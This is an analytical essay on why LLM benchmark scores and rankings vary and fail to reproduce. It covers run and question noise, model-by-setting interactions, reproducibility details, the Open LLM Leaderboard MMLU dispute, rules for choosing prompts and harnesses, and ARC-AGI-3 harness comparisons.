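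Model comparisons on about 100 questions are still common. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx ranked five readers on human-written questions and on questions generated by a language model, with 94 to 100 of each kind per dataset (*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, 2025). The two rankings often disagreed, and tau was sometimes negative. They suggest that the two kinds of question involve different tasks and that the generated ones may favour the style of certain models. Sampling error could also account for part of the disagreement. Splitting the human-written questions at random and comparing the rankings from the two halves would show how much.

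### Variation between runs

*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, shows that a clear lead can disappear when the evaluator repeats a run. The scores below are averages over 90 answerable questions for two configurations of the system, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 1.433 | 1.422 | 1.400 |
| Configuration C | 1.544 | 1.400 | 1.433 |

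C leads by 0.111 in the first run, trails by 0.022 in the second and leads by 0.033 in the third. A team that stopped after the first run would have reported C as the clear winner.

Wang separates this run noise from question noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If the evaluator runs each of n questions K times and averages the marks, the standard error is

√[(question variance + run variance/K)/n]

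Repeating runs reduces only the run noise, not the question noise. This can still help a lot, because Wang found that run noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable at the 5% level without pairing. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

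*ReasonBENCH* (2025) is compatible with this result, even though it attributes only 0.6% of the variance in its comparison of models to repetition. That figure appears to measure whether a whole run scores higher or lower than another. If a model gains one question and loses another between runs, its total stays the same and the change is counted in the unexplained variance, which was 26.7%.

Results can vary even when the model always chooses its most probable next token. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which computing infrastructure caused accuracy under this setting to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points. Retrieval can add more variation. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) replaced about a fifth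 of the retrieved passages at random and ran each setting three times on the same 500 questions. Scores varied more in settings that retrieved more passages, although three runs give only a rough estimate of variation.

### The part of the variance that reverses rankings

Standard errors show how precisely a benchmark measures a gap under one setting. To find out how often the gap would reverse under others, researchers divide the variation in scores into parts:

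score = overall average + model + setting + question + (model × setting) + (model × question) + residual

The model and setting parts are average effects, the question part reflects question difficulty, and the model-by-setting part is the interaction between model and setting. The residual contains run noise and any variation the other parts don't capture.

When two models are tested under the same setting and on the same questions, the setting and question parts cancel out of the difference between their scores. The model-by-question part and the residual remain, but they average out as the number of questions grows. The model-by-setting part does not, so it is the only part that can reverse the models' order when the number of questions is unlimited.

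Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, separates relative error from absolute error. Relative error includes only the variation that changes the rank order, while absolute error also includes the variation that shifts every score together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, uses this distinction.

The BrowseComp-Plus scores for ten agents and two retrievers divide as follows:

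| Part | All ten agents | The five from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 83.0% | 0.6% |
| Retriever | 14.9% | 93.5% |
| Model × retriever | 2.0% | 5.9% |

Eight of the 45 pairs of agents changed order, even though the interaction was only 2%. The percentage is small because the ten agents' average accuracy ranges from about 7% to 63%, which makes the model part very large. Among the middle five, the interaction is nine times the model part, so the retriever largely decides their order. Sampling error inflates the interaction, but if the samples were independent, it would account for only about a sixth of the interaction among those five. It is therefore more useful to compare the interaction with the differences among the models whose order is in question.

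### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Gringras's study shows how an average can hide an interaction between scaffold and model. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, a scaffold called map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.2 points, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 gained 18.8.

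Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in models' composite scores that reflects stable differences between them:

G = model variance / (model variance + relative error variance)

The estimate for the composite ranking was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. A value of 1 means that other conditions of the same kind would give the same ranking, and 0 means that the ranking is no help in predicting the ranking under those conditions. Six models and four benchmarks were too few to tell whether the composite ranking was nearly worthless or very good.

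Messing directly estimates the model-by-setting variation for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Across 17 models and six agent harnesses, which supply the model's instructions and tools, the standard deviation of the model-by-harness effect was 3.5 points. The published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When the intervals also included harness variation and the choice of tasks, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

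That standard deviation roughly indicates how large a lead must be to hold across most harnesses. The gap between two models varies from harness to harness with a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a lead of 2 points averaged over harnesses would reverse in about 34% of them, a lead of 5 points in about 16%, and a lead of 10 points in about 2%. Testing on more tasks would not change these figures.

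More data can even make a conventional interval less trustworthy. Messing used language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and computed nominal 95% intervals from one prompt and one judge. With 2,000 matches, these intervals contained the average over all prompts and judges only 78% of the time, much less often than with 100 matches, because they had narrowed around the result for that one prompt and judge.

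Prompt variation was much smaller on MMLU. Messing attributes about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score to the questions, 10.5% to the interaction between questions and models, and 2.7% to prompts. All four prompts asked for a letter. Many responses to a fifth prompt, which didn't ask for one, were cut off, and marking those as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. Estimates of prompt variance depend heavily on whether the evaluator counts parsing failures as wrong answers.

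Neuhof and Benjamini also found that the choice of prompts affected MMLU rankings less than the choice of subjects. Their data covered 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 prompts, with 100 questions per subject. Almost every model had a clear rank when they tested whether rankings would hold for new prompts, but the ranges of possible ranks widened when they tested whether rankings would hold for new subjects, and three models could each have been fourth. Reducing the prompts to 57, to match the number of subjects, gave similar results. These clear ranks are for scores averaged over many prompts, which a leaderboard that uses one prompt doesn't have.

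Two other variance decompositions do not show whether a setting affects some models more than others. According to Messing, *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes nearly half of performance variance to changes in the input that preserve its meaning. Its method divides the variance in correctness among the question, the wording and the run, so it measures only how unsteady answers are. Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, found that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average, but it did not estimate the interaction between judges and the models they mark.

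## Reproducing a reported score

A second team can reproduce a published score only if it makes the same choices as the first team, including some that the first team may not have noticed making. Even then, run noise can make the two scores differ slightly. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, this noise persists even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most probable next token, because of effects such as the way a provider groups requests into batches. Since both teams use the same questions, a difference larger than run noise suggests that some setting differs.

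### What the second team needs to know

The rows from "Corpus" to "Passage order" apply only to benchmarks with retrieval.

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, serving software | The second team tests different weights, or the same weights served badly |
| Test items | Version, subset, any random selection | The two teams score different questions |
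| Corpus | Snapshot and date | Evidence has appeared, changed or vanished |
| Passage splitting | Length, overlap, rules for discarding text | The split removes an answer before the search begins |
| Retriever | Version, index settings, form of the query, any reranking | The same question brings back different passages |
| k | Number of passages requested | The prompt holds more or less evidence and distraction |
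| Truncation | Token limit, and which text the harness drops | The model reads fewer passages than k implies |
| Passage order | Position of the best passage | The evidence moves to a place the model uses less well |
| Prompt | Full text, system message, demonstrations and their order | The model answers in another form, or understands the task differently |
| Decoding | Temperature, reasoning effort, number of runs | One lucky run passes for the model's usual score |
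| Token budget | Maximum output, stop sequences | Responses end before the answer |
| Answer reading | Parsing code, or the judge's prompt and version | Correct answers count as wrong |
| Scorer | Metric, treatment of errors, method of averaging | The same responses give a different total |

A model's name omits many details needed to reproduce its score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some providers returned empty or shortened responses, and some enforced lower token limits than they advertised. When Epoch used gpt-oss-120B on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting was not passed on correctly, so low, medium and high effort performed the same. An evaluator could report "high effort" without knowing that the model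 never received the instruction.

These faults can also affect rankings. Epoch found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so a leaderboard that tests models soon after release may place new ones too low. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the effect, because Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores.

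Two teams can also score different questions under the same benchmark name. According to Epoch, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to evaluate o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. A model that solved 70% of those 477 problems would score 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, one benchmark had 47,910 questions in its paper and 3,000 in its public release.

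Sometimes the selection of examples changes unintentionally. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. They couldn't do this for a task about matching product listings, because the data-processing software now ordered the rows differently and the same HELM recipe picked different examples. On a reasoning task, the official responses from the open model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text that scored slightly above zero. Without the saved responses, that difference could have looked like a small gain in ability.

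Passage splitting, truncation and k depend on one another. Muthyam cut paragraphs into fixed-length passages and discarded very short leftovers. With 80-token passages, 23 of 500 questions lost their answers before any search, compared with 3 for 140-token passages. The prompt had room for about 452 tokens of retrieved text, enough for five of the short passages but only three complete long ones. Reporting only "k = 5" would not distinguish these two setups.

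A missing prompt does not always matter much. Epoch compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, which used four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Modern reasoning models seem fairly insensitive to the prompt on simple tests like this one. For agents, the program surrounding the model matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, switching that program changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

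Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama 2 7B on a Wikipedia dataset when the software divides the model's total error by the number of tokens, and 8.79 when it divides by the number of words. A reader who saw both figures labeled only "perplexity" would think one team had a much worse model.

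### Live web search

A score from live web search depends on a search index that the evaluator cannot save or inspect. Between two runs, site owners add, edit and delete pages, and the search company may change how it ranks them. A team that repeats the test a month later and gets different search results therefore cannot tell which of these changes caused the difference.

Suppose model A is tested in March and model B takes the same test in September, and B scores 3 points higher. B may search better, or the web may have become more useful for the test. Epoch points out that an agent may also find the benchmark itself online, or a site that has copied some of its problems, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. That list and its date are part of the test setting.

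Saving every query and returned page lets another team re-mark the answers or give the same pages to another reader. But the team can't use the saved pages to test a new search agent fairly, because the new agent will write different queries, and nobody knows what the search engine would have returned for them.

A fixed corpus removes this obstacle, since any agent can run any query against the same documents. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed set of web pages, and *BERGEN* uses a single public copy of Wikipedia, split into 24.8 million passages of 100 words, each preceded by its article's title. A second team also needs the same retriever and index settings, which it can obtain.

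Searching a fixed corpus is less realistic than searching the live web. The corpus goes out of date, so it cannot test questions about current events. It is also tidier than the web. BrowseComp-Plus dropped questions whose evidence could not be downloaded, so an agent can reach the evidence for all the rest, while real searchers run into dead links, paywalls and pages that contradict one another. Once a corpus is public, developers may also train later models on it, and those models could then answer some questions without searching.

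These drawbacks matter most to someone who wants to know how well a product will work on today's web, though a live test can measure that only for the day it runs. They matter less for comparing two models, because both run under the same artificial conditions. The models' order could still differ on the live web if one handles unreliable pages better, which the *DeepResearchGym* comparison did not rule out.

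### What published results disclose

In 2024, *BERGEN* tabulated the set-ups of six earlier studies of retrieval-augmented generation and concluded that "Everybody uses their own setup!" Four of the six studies tested models on Natural Questions. Only two of those four searched the same collection, and one gave its readers 10 passages while the other gave 25, 50 or 100. Two of the six studies used a web search engine. Readers therefore can't be compared directly between any two rows of the table, even where the dataset is the same.

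Two projects from June 2026 suggest that disclosure is still poor across AI evaluation. One of them, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), checked whether about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models came with the minimum information needed to run them again. For ordinary benchmarks this was only the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens, and for agents it also included details such as the harness. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

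For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outside evaluators, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Independent checks were also rare, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of all the pairs examined. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be noise.

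The figure of 96.5% may be too pessimistic, because Reuel and colleagues built the collection largely with software that converts leaderboards and logs, which could have missed a temperature that a developer published in an appendix. It may also be too generous, because the minimum does not include the retriever, the corpus or k, so a retrieval score could be reported with every required setting and still be impossible to reproduce.

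Batzner and colleagues found similar gaps in their own database. On average across 31 reporting formats, 23% of entries included the temperature and 27% included the platform that ran the model. Reuel and colleagues took their data on evaluation runs from the same project, so the two findings are not independent.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard dispute

In 2023, users of a popular ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran the ranking, and its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs meant to run MMLU.

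The leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Meta had adapted the original code from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley. The third version was HELM's. All three put five demonstrations in the prompt and asked the same questions. The wording differed slightly, since EleutherAI's prompt left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The larger difference was in how each version decided what the model had answered:

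- The original code used symbol scoring, which compares only the four letters.
- HELM took the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary. If that was anything other than the correct letter, the answer was wrong.
- EleutherAI's harness used a form of hybrid scoring, comparing complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three. Ranks are in brackets.

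| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% (1) | 63.7% (1) | 48.8% (2) |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% (2) | 58.3% (2) | 45.7% (3) |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% (3) | 57.1% (3) | 52.7% (1) |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% (4) | 47.1% (4) | 37.7% (4) |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% (5) | 33.9% (5) | 34.2% (6) |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% (6) | 27.5% (7) | 34.0% (7) |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% (7) | 25.6% (8) | 33.3% (8) |
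| Falcon 7B | 25.4% (8) | 27.8% (6) | 35.0% (5) |

LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by 7.8 points with the original code but loses by 3.9 with EleutherAI's. These two implementations order 5 of the 28 pairs of models differently (tau = 0.64). The original code and HELM disagree on the order of only two pairs, both among models that score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

EleutherAI's method also halved the gap between the best and worst models, from 38 points to 19. The three weakest models gained 7 to 10 points over the original code, probably because a model that has not learned to link letters with answers can still assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer. The stronger LLaMA models lost 9 to 15 points. The change in scoring explains these shifts better than the change in wording does, because removing the subject line hardly affected the MMLU ranking in later experiments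 by Alzahrani and colleagues.

EleutherAI's volunteers then rewrote the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard. "MMLU, five-shot, EleutherAI harness" could therefore refer to either of two methods that rank different models first. The three columns are repeatable because Hugging Face had published the commit hash of each version it tested, which identifies one exact state of the code.

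Even using the exact harness was not enough to reproduce a leaderboard score. In *MMLU reproducibility issue* (August 2023), the user ykoreeda reported that a plain average of the harness's subject scores did not match the leaderboard's MMLU figure. Hugging Face replied that it processed the harness's output with its own code. It has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

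### Shared software and common records

One way evaluators can avoid a repeat of that dispute is to publish everything the harness sent and received. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) includes every raw prompt and prediction, so anyone can look for parsing errors without running a model. Stanford CRFM, the centre behind HELM, produced it partly because developers were reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts.

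People who use the same evaluation harness can still choose different options. OLMES, a standard from the Allen Institute for AI, fixes the prompt format, demonstrations and scoring rule for a set of multiple-choice benchmarks. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on Inspect, an open evaluation framework, with consistent, documented settings for all models.

Every Eval Ever standardises the record of an evaluation instead of the test itself. Each entry is a file recording who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what the metric means. A second file can hold the individual responses. Converters produce these files from the logs of HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness. The format accepts incomplete records and keeps conflicting ones, so the database can hold both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, as valid results of different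 methods. This helps readers see that two scores are not comparable, but settings that nobody recorded are still missing.

Official guidance is recent and voluntary. NIST released the first public draft of its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's July 2026 document builds on that draft. It recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and any judge model, along with the model version, provider, commit hash and all relevant settings. It also recommends a small trial run to check that results broadly agree with the developer's scores, since a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model.

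That last piece of advice is sensible, but following it makes later agreement between the scores less informative. An evaluator who looks for faults only until the score matches the developer's will miss errors that happen to produce a match. Epoch describes much the same routine, in which evaluators of open models try different providers until they can reproduce known scores.

Independent runs often reproduce published scores. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. This comparison is lenient, though. For a model that gets 80% of 198 questions right, the usual standard error is 2.8 points, so a developer's score could be 5 points too high without the difference being significant. A paired comparison would be stricter.

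### Search tools and context in recent releases

Developers' announcements now label some settings that affect rankings, but not consistently. R&D World (2026) collected scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's release documents in June 2026. On BrowseComp, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team of agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is listed at 84.4%, with no label for the number of agents. That is 0.1 points above Opus 4.8's single-agent score and 4.1 points below its team score.

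The same table lists separate scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 leads the earlier Mythos Preview by 59.0% to 56.8% without tools but trails it by 64.5% to 64.7% with them. The second gap is too small to mean much, but readers who saw only one comparison would judge the newer model's progress differently depending on which one it was. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the table labels GPT-5.5's score "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own agent program, but adds no note to the Anthropic models' scores.

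System cards, the long technical documents that accompany model releases, can include details that another team needs to reproduce a score. The appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, includes the prompt for the judge that graded BrowseComp-Plus answers and a section on a "new context tool". The prompt affects which answers count as correct, and the tool may affect how much the agent can read.

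Context has since become harder to describe with a single number. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model can keep notes in Codex when its context window fills up, and can search earlier windows for details the notes left out. The model then retrieves passages from its own history. A second team that matched the window size but used a different agent program would give the model a different form of memory.

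### Repeating the score or the conclusion

Anyone with the same models and code should be able to reproduce all three MMLU columns in Hugging Face's table. One team could confirm that Falcon 40B scores 52.7% and LLaMA 65B 48.8%, while another, using a different column, could confirm that Falcon scores 55.8% and LLaMA 63.6%. Both would have reproduced a published result, but they would disagree about which model is better. An exact repeat can expose a bug, a misprint or an undisclosed setting, but it cannot show whether a ranking would hold under different settings because it keeps them all the same.

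A conclusion can also hold when a score fails to repeat. Falcon 40B scores 1.3 points higher with HELM than with the original code, which would be a problem for a team trying to match the number. But the top five models are in the same order under both, so a team that wanted to know whether Falcon 40B beats LLaMA 30B would get the same answer from either.

Testing models as agents involves further choices that can affect whether a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Batzner and colleagues looked at results for two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Each model ran in two agent programs, Claude Code and CORE-Agent. Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one model and lowered that of the other. Repeating the runs in only one program would give a more precise estimate of the gap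 between the models, but it wouldn't show how much of that gap came from the program.

Testing a conclusion means deliberately changing a setting, and the work required depends on the setting. If the responses were saved, a second team can try another parser or judge without running the ranked models again. Changing the prompt, retriever or k requires new responses from every model in the ranking.

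## Choosing settings for a fair comparison

Evaluators commonly use one of four rules to rank models tested under several settings. They can use one shared setting for all models, tune the setting for each model, average each model's scores over a stated range of settings, or rank the models by their lowest scores in that range. The same results can put different models first under different rules.

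### Four rules and one table

The invented scores below are the percentages of test questions that three models answer correctly with three different prompts.

| Model | Short answer | Five demonstrations | Written reasoning | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 60 | 54 | 62 | 54 |
| B | 48 | 57 | 78 | 61 | 48 |
| C | 60 | 61 | 56 | 59 | 56 |

The averages are (72 + 60 + 54)/3 = 62 for A, (48 + 57 + 78)/3 = 61 for B and (60 + 61 + 56)/3 = 59 for C.

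To tune prompts individually, the evaluator first tries all three on separate tuning questions, then tests each model with only the prompt that worked best for it. Suppose this selects short answers for A and written reasoning for B. C does about equally well with all three prompts on the tuning questions, but short answers happen to come out slightly ahead. C is therefore tested with short answers and scores 60, although it would have scored 61 with demonstrations.

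| Rule | What the evaluator wants to know | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared setting (five demonstrations) | Which model is best under these exact conditions? | 60 | 57 | 61 | C |
| Individual tuning | Which model is best once someone has set it up well? | 72 | 78 | 60 | B |
| Average | Which model is best if the prompt could be any of the three? | 62 | 61 | 59 | A |
| Worst case | Which model has the highest minimum score? | 54 | 48 | 56 | C |

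Each model wins under at least one rule for choosing settings. When the models share a setting, A wins if the prompt asks for short answers, and B wins if it asks for written reasoning.

### The case for and against each rule

A shared setting is easy to run and check. Every model gets the same instructions, limits and scoring, so a developer can't raise its own model's score by working harder on the prompt. The main objection is that identical conditions may suit one model much better than another. For example, RedSage-Bench applied its stop sequence to every model, which lowered Qwen3.6's score by almost 86 points.

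An evaluator can measure how unfair a shared setting is by subtracting each model's score under it from that model's best score under any setting. In the invented table, B scores 30 points below its best with the short-answer prompt and 21 below with the demonstrations. Written reasoning is the least unfair prompt, but it still leaves A 18 points below its best, so no shared setting suits all three models.

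A shared setting can work much better on real benchmarks. In Parupudi's grid of 26 settings, ten of the twelve models score within about 1.5 points of their highest scores at the reference setting. The largest gap is 6.1 points, for Llama 3.2 3B. Ranking the models by their highest scores instead of their reference scores reverses only 3 of the 66 pairs (tau = 0.91). When a shared setting brings models this close to their highest scores, tuning each model separately adds little. A pilot run of several settings on a few hundred questions would usually show whether this is the case.

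The best argument for individual tuning is that people who deploy a model adjust it. They rewrite prompts that work badly and change the number of retrieved passages, and the best number differs between models. A comparison that forbids these adjustments may measure performance that no competent user would get. However, individual tuning also favors the model whose team tries more settings. Suppose the true accuracies of different prompts follow the same normal distribution for two models, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A team that tries 2 prompts and keeps the better one gains 1.7 points on average, while a team that tries 20 and keeps the best gains 5.6, so two equally good models end up almost 4 points apart.

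Testing on separate questions corrects for luck in choosing a prompt, since the prompt with the highest tuning score probably owes part of that score to chance. A model that received more tuning keeps its advantage, because the extra gain is real. To equalise effort as well, the evaluator has to give every model the same candidate prompts, search method and budget, as Aali and colleagues did when they tuned HELM's prompts with DSPy. Even then, whoever designs the candidates can favour a model. Google's method of combining chains of thought set a separate threshold for each model, but only Gemini Ultra gained from the method's fallback.

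Averaging suits an evaluator who can't predict which prompt people will use. It also makes the ranking less dependent on one unlucky choice of wording. Its weakness is that the evaluator decides what goes into the average. Let w1, w2 and w3 be the weights of short answers, demonstrations and written reasoning in the invented table. A beats B when

24 × w1 + 3 × w2 > 24 × w3

With equal weights, A's 24-point lead on short answers cancels its 24-point deficit on written reasoning, so A ranks first because of its 3-point lead with demonstrations. If the evaluator adds a second reasoning prompt that gives the same scores as the first, A's average falls to 60 and B's rises to 65.25, which puts B first because the evaluator has counted nearly the same setting twice.

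Weights based on actual use are easier to defend than equal weights. If users ask for reasoning in 70% of logged requests, written reasoning should get a weight of 0.7. Where users differ too much for one set of weights, the evaluator can publish several rankings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) selects a small set from rankings divided by language and type of task. One ranking reaches the paper's 95% coverage target at the loosest thresholds, but a stricter threshold requires five.

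Ranking by the worst case makes sense when a bad result has serious consequences and the person deploying the model can't control how others phrase their requests. In the invented table, C ranks first because its lowest score is 56, compared with 54 for A and 48 for B. But one setting can determine the ranking. Without the short-answer prompt, B's minimum becomes 57 and B ranks first. Adding settings can lower a model's minimum but never raise it, so the rule puts models tested under more settings at a disadvantage.

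Ranking models by their lowest score can be very misleading. In Parupudi's results, it moves Qwen3 14B from sixth place to first with 55.9%, and Gemma 4 31B from first to ninth with 30.6%. The resulting order is almost unrelated to the reference ranking (tau = −0.03). Gemma's low score probably comes from a likelihood prompt without answer options, a setup that a company choosing a chatbot would never use. A worst case is informative only after the evaluator has removed settings that are broken or irrelevant to the intended use.

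### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal of each game. At each step, it sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and the moves it can make. A score of 100% means it finished every level in no more moves than the human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The provider adapter lets a model use the context features its developer designed. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue.

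OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, covered in November. It used the provider adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, lists the scores from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | None listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
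| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard harness in November. Fable 5.2 leads Astra on that harness by 9 to 11 points, depending on which of the two figures is used.

Astra's 100% and Fable's 79% or 81.2% come from different harnesses, so they do not show that Astra is the better model. Astra's score rises by almost 30 points with the adapter, which is more than its lead over Fable. With the adapter, Fable might also reach 100%, or it might gain much less.

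The standard scores compare the models more fairly, but they measure a narrower ability. They show that Fable does better when a model has to rely on its own notes, which doesn't mean it would do better in a product that preserves the model's reasoning. Astra and Gemini are easier to compare because Astra leads under both harnesses. But the adapter scores are so close to the maximum that the 2.5-point gap is a poor guide to how far apart the two models would be on harder games.

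OpenAI argued in July that the official harness understated its models' abilities. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize argues that the official harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI is describing what its customers can get and ARC Prize wants the same test for everyone. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

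Sharing a harness still leaves other choices open. ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort setting changes the score by 45 points on the standard harness and by 3 with the adapter. On the standard harness, the gap between two models could therefore be very different at "medium" than at "max". Using the same label for both models doesn't ensure a fair comparison either, because one developer's "max" may use less computation than another's. A spending limit would be easier to apply across developers, although it would not necessarily favour low effort. On the standard harness, the max run cost $26,098 and the run without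 reasoning cost $49,791.

Results on the benchmark also show how much tuning can raise scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. In ARC Prize's testing, GPT-5.6 Sol with max effort scored 13.33% on the public games. It scored 95.35% in Schema, and Schema with Anthropic's models scored 98.98%.

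These figures show that the harness has a large effect, but they are not a fair ranking of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher of the two scores. For Anthropic, the first run used Opus 4.8 and the second used Fable 5, so the total combines scores from two models. For OpenAI, the second run used Sol with more effort. Keeping the better of two attempts also means selecting on the test games themselves, which using separate questions for selection would prevent.

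### Giving every model the same training

Evaluators can also give every model the same training on a task before testing it, a 2025 method called train-before-test. Released models may differ in how much they were trained on similar questions. A model trained on thousands of school mathematics problems in the benchmark's format has an advantage that may not carry over to a slightly different set of problems. Equal training is meant to reduce that advantage. It is a form of individual tuning that adjusts each model's weights instead of its prompt.

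The evidence for the method is that it makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes earlier work which found that rankings often varied substantially between related tasks, and that fine-tuning every model on the task made them more consistent. The paper gets similar results with reinforcement learning, without needing a set of training examples. In its main demonstration, the models as released ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, but their rankings became much more consistent after the training. The paper also checks the method on held-out questions, in case the models had overfitted the test set.

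Greater agreement between two mathematics benchmarks does not show that a ranking would stay the same with a different prompt or retriever. Training would probably reduce some prompt effects, since a model that has practised a task usually learns how to format its answers, but no result here measures that.

A more basic objection is that train-before-test evaluates a different model from the one people can use. Training could put a model that often formats its answers unreadably ahead of a rival, but anyone using the released version would still get the unreadable answers. The method is therefore a good guide for developers who plan to fine-tune a model, but not for customers who will use it as released. Evaluators also can't freely apply it to commercial models with private weights.

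### Comparing whole systems and comparing models

A buyer choosing between two research assistants gets each model together with a search tool, a form of memory and an agent program. The right test for that buyer is to run each product as sold, with the same questions, scoring and limit on time or money. The buyer doesn't need to know which part made the winner better.

Evaluators should then report the result under the name of the whole system. ARC Prize does this with PRO-LONG, a harness that let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not equate them with the results of its human testers, who had no such tools.

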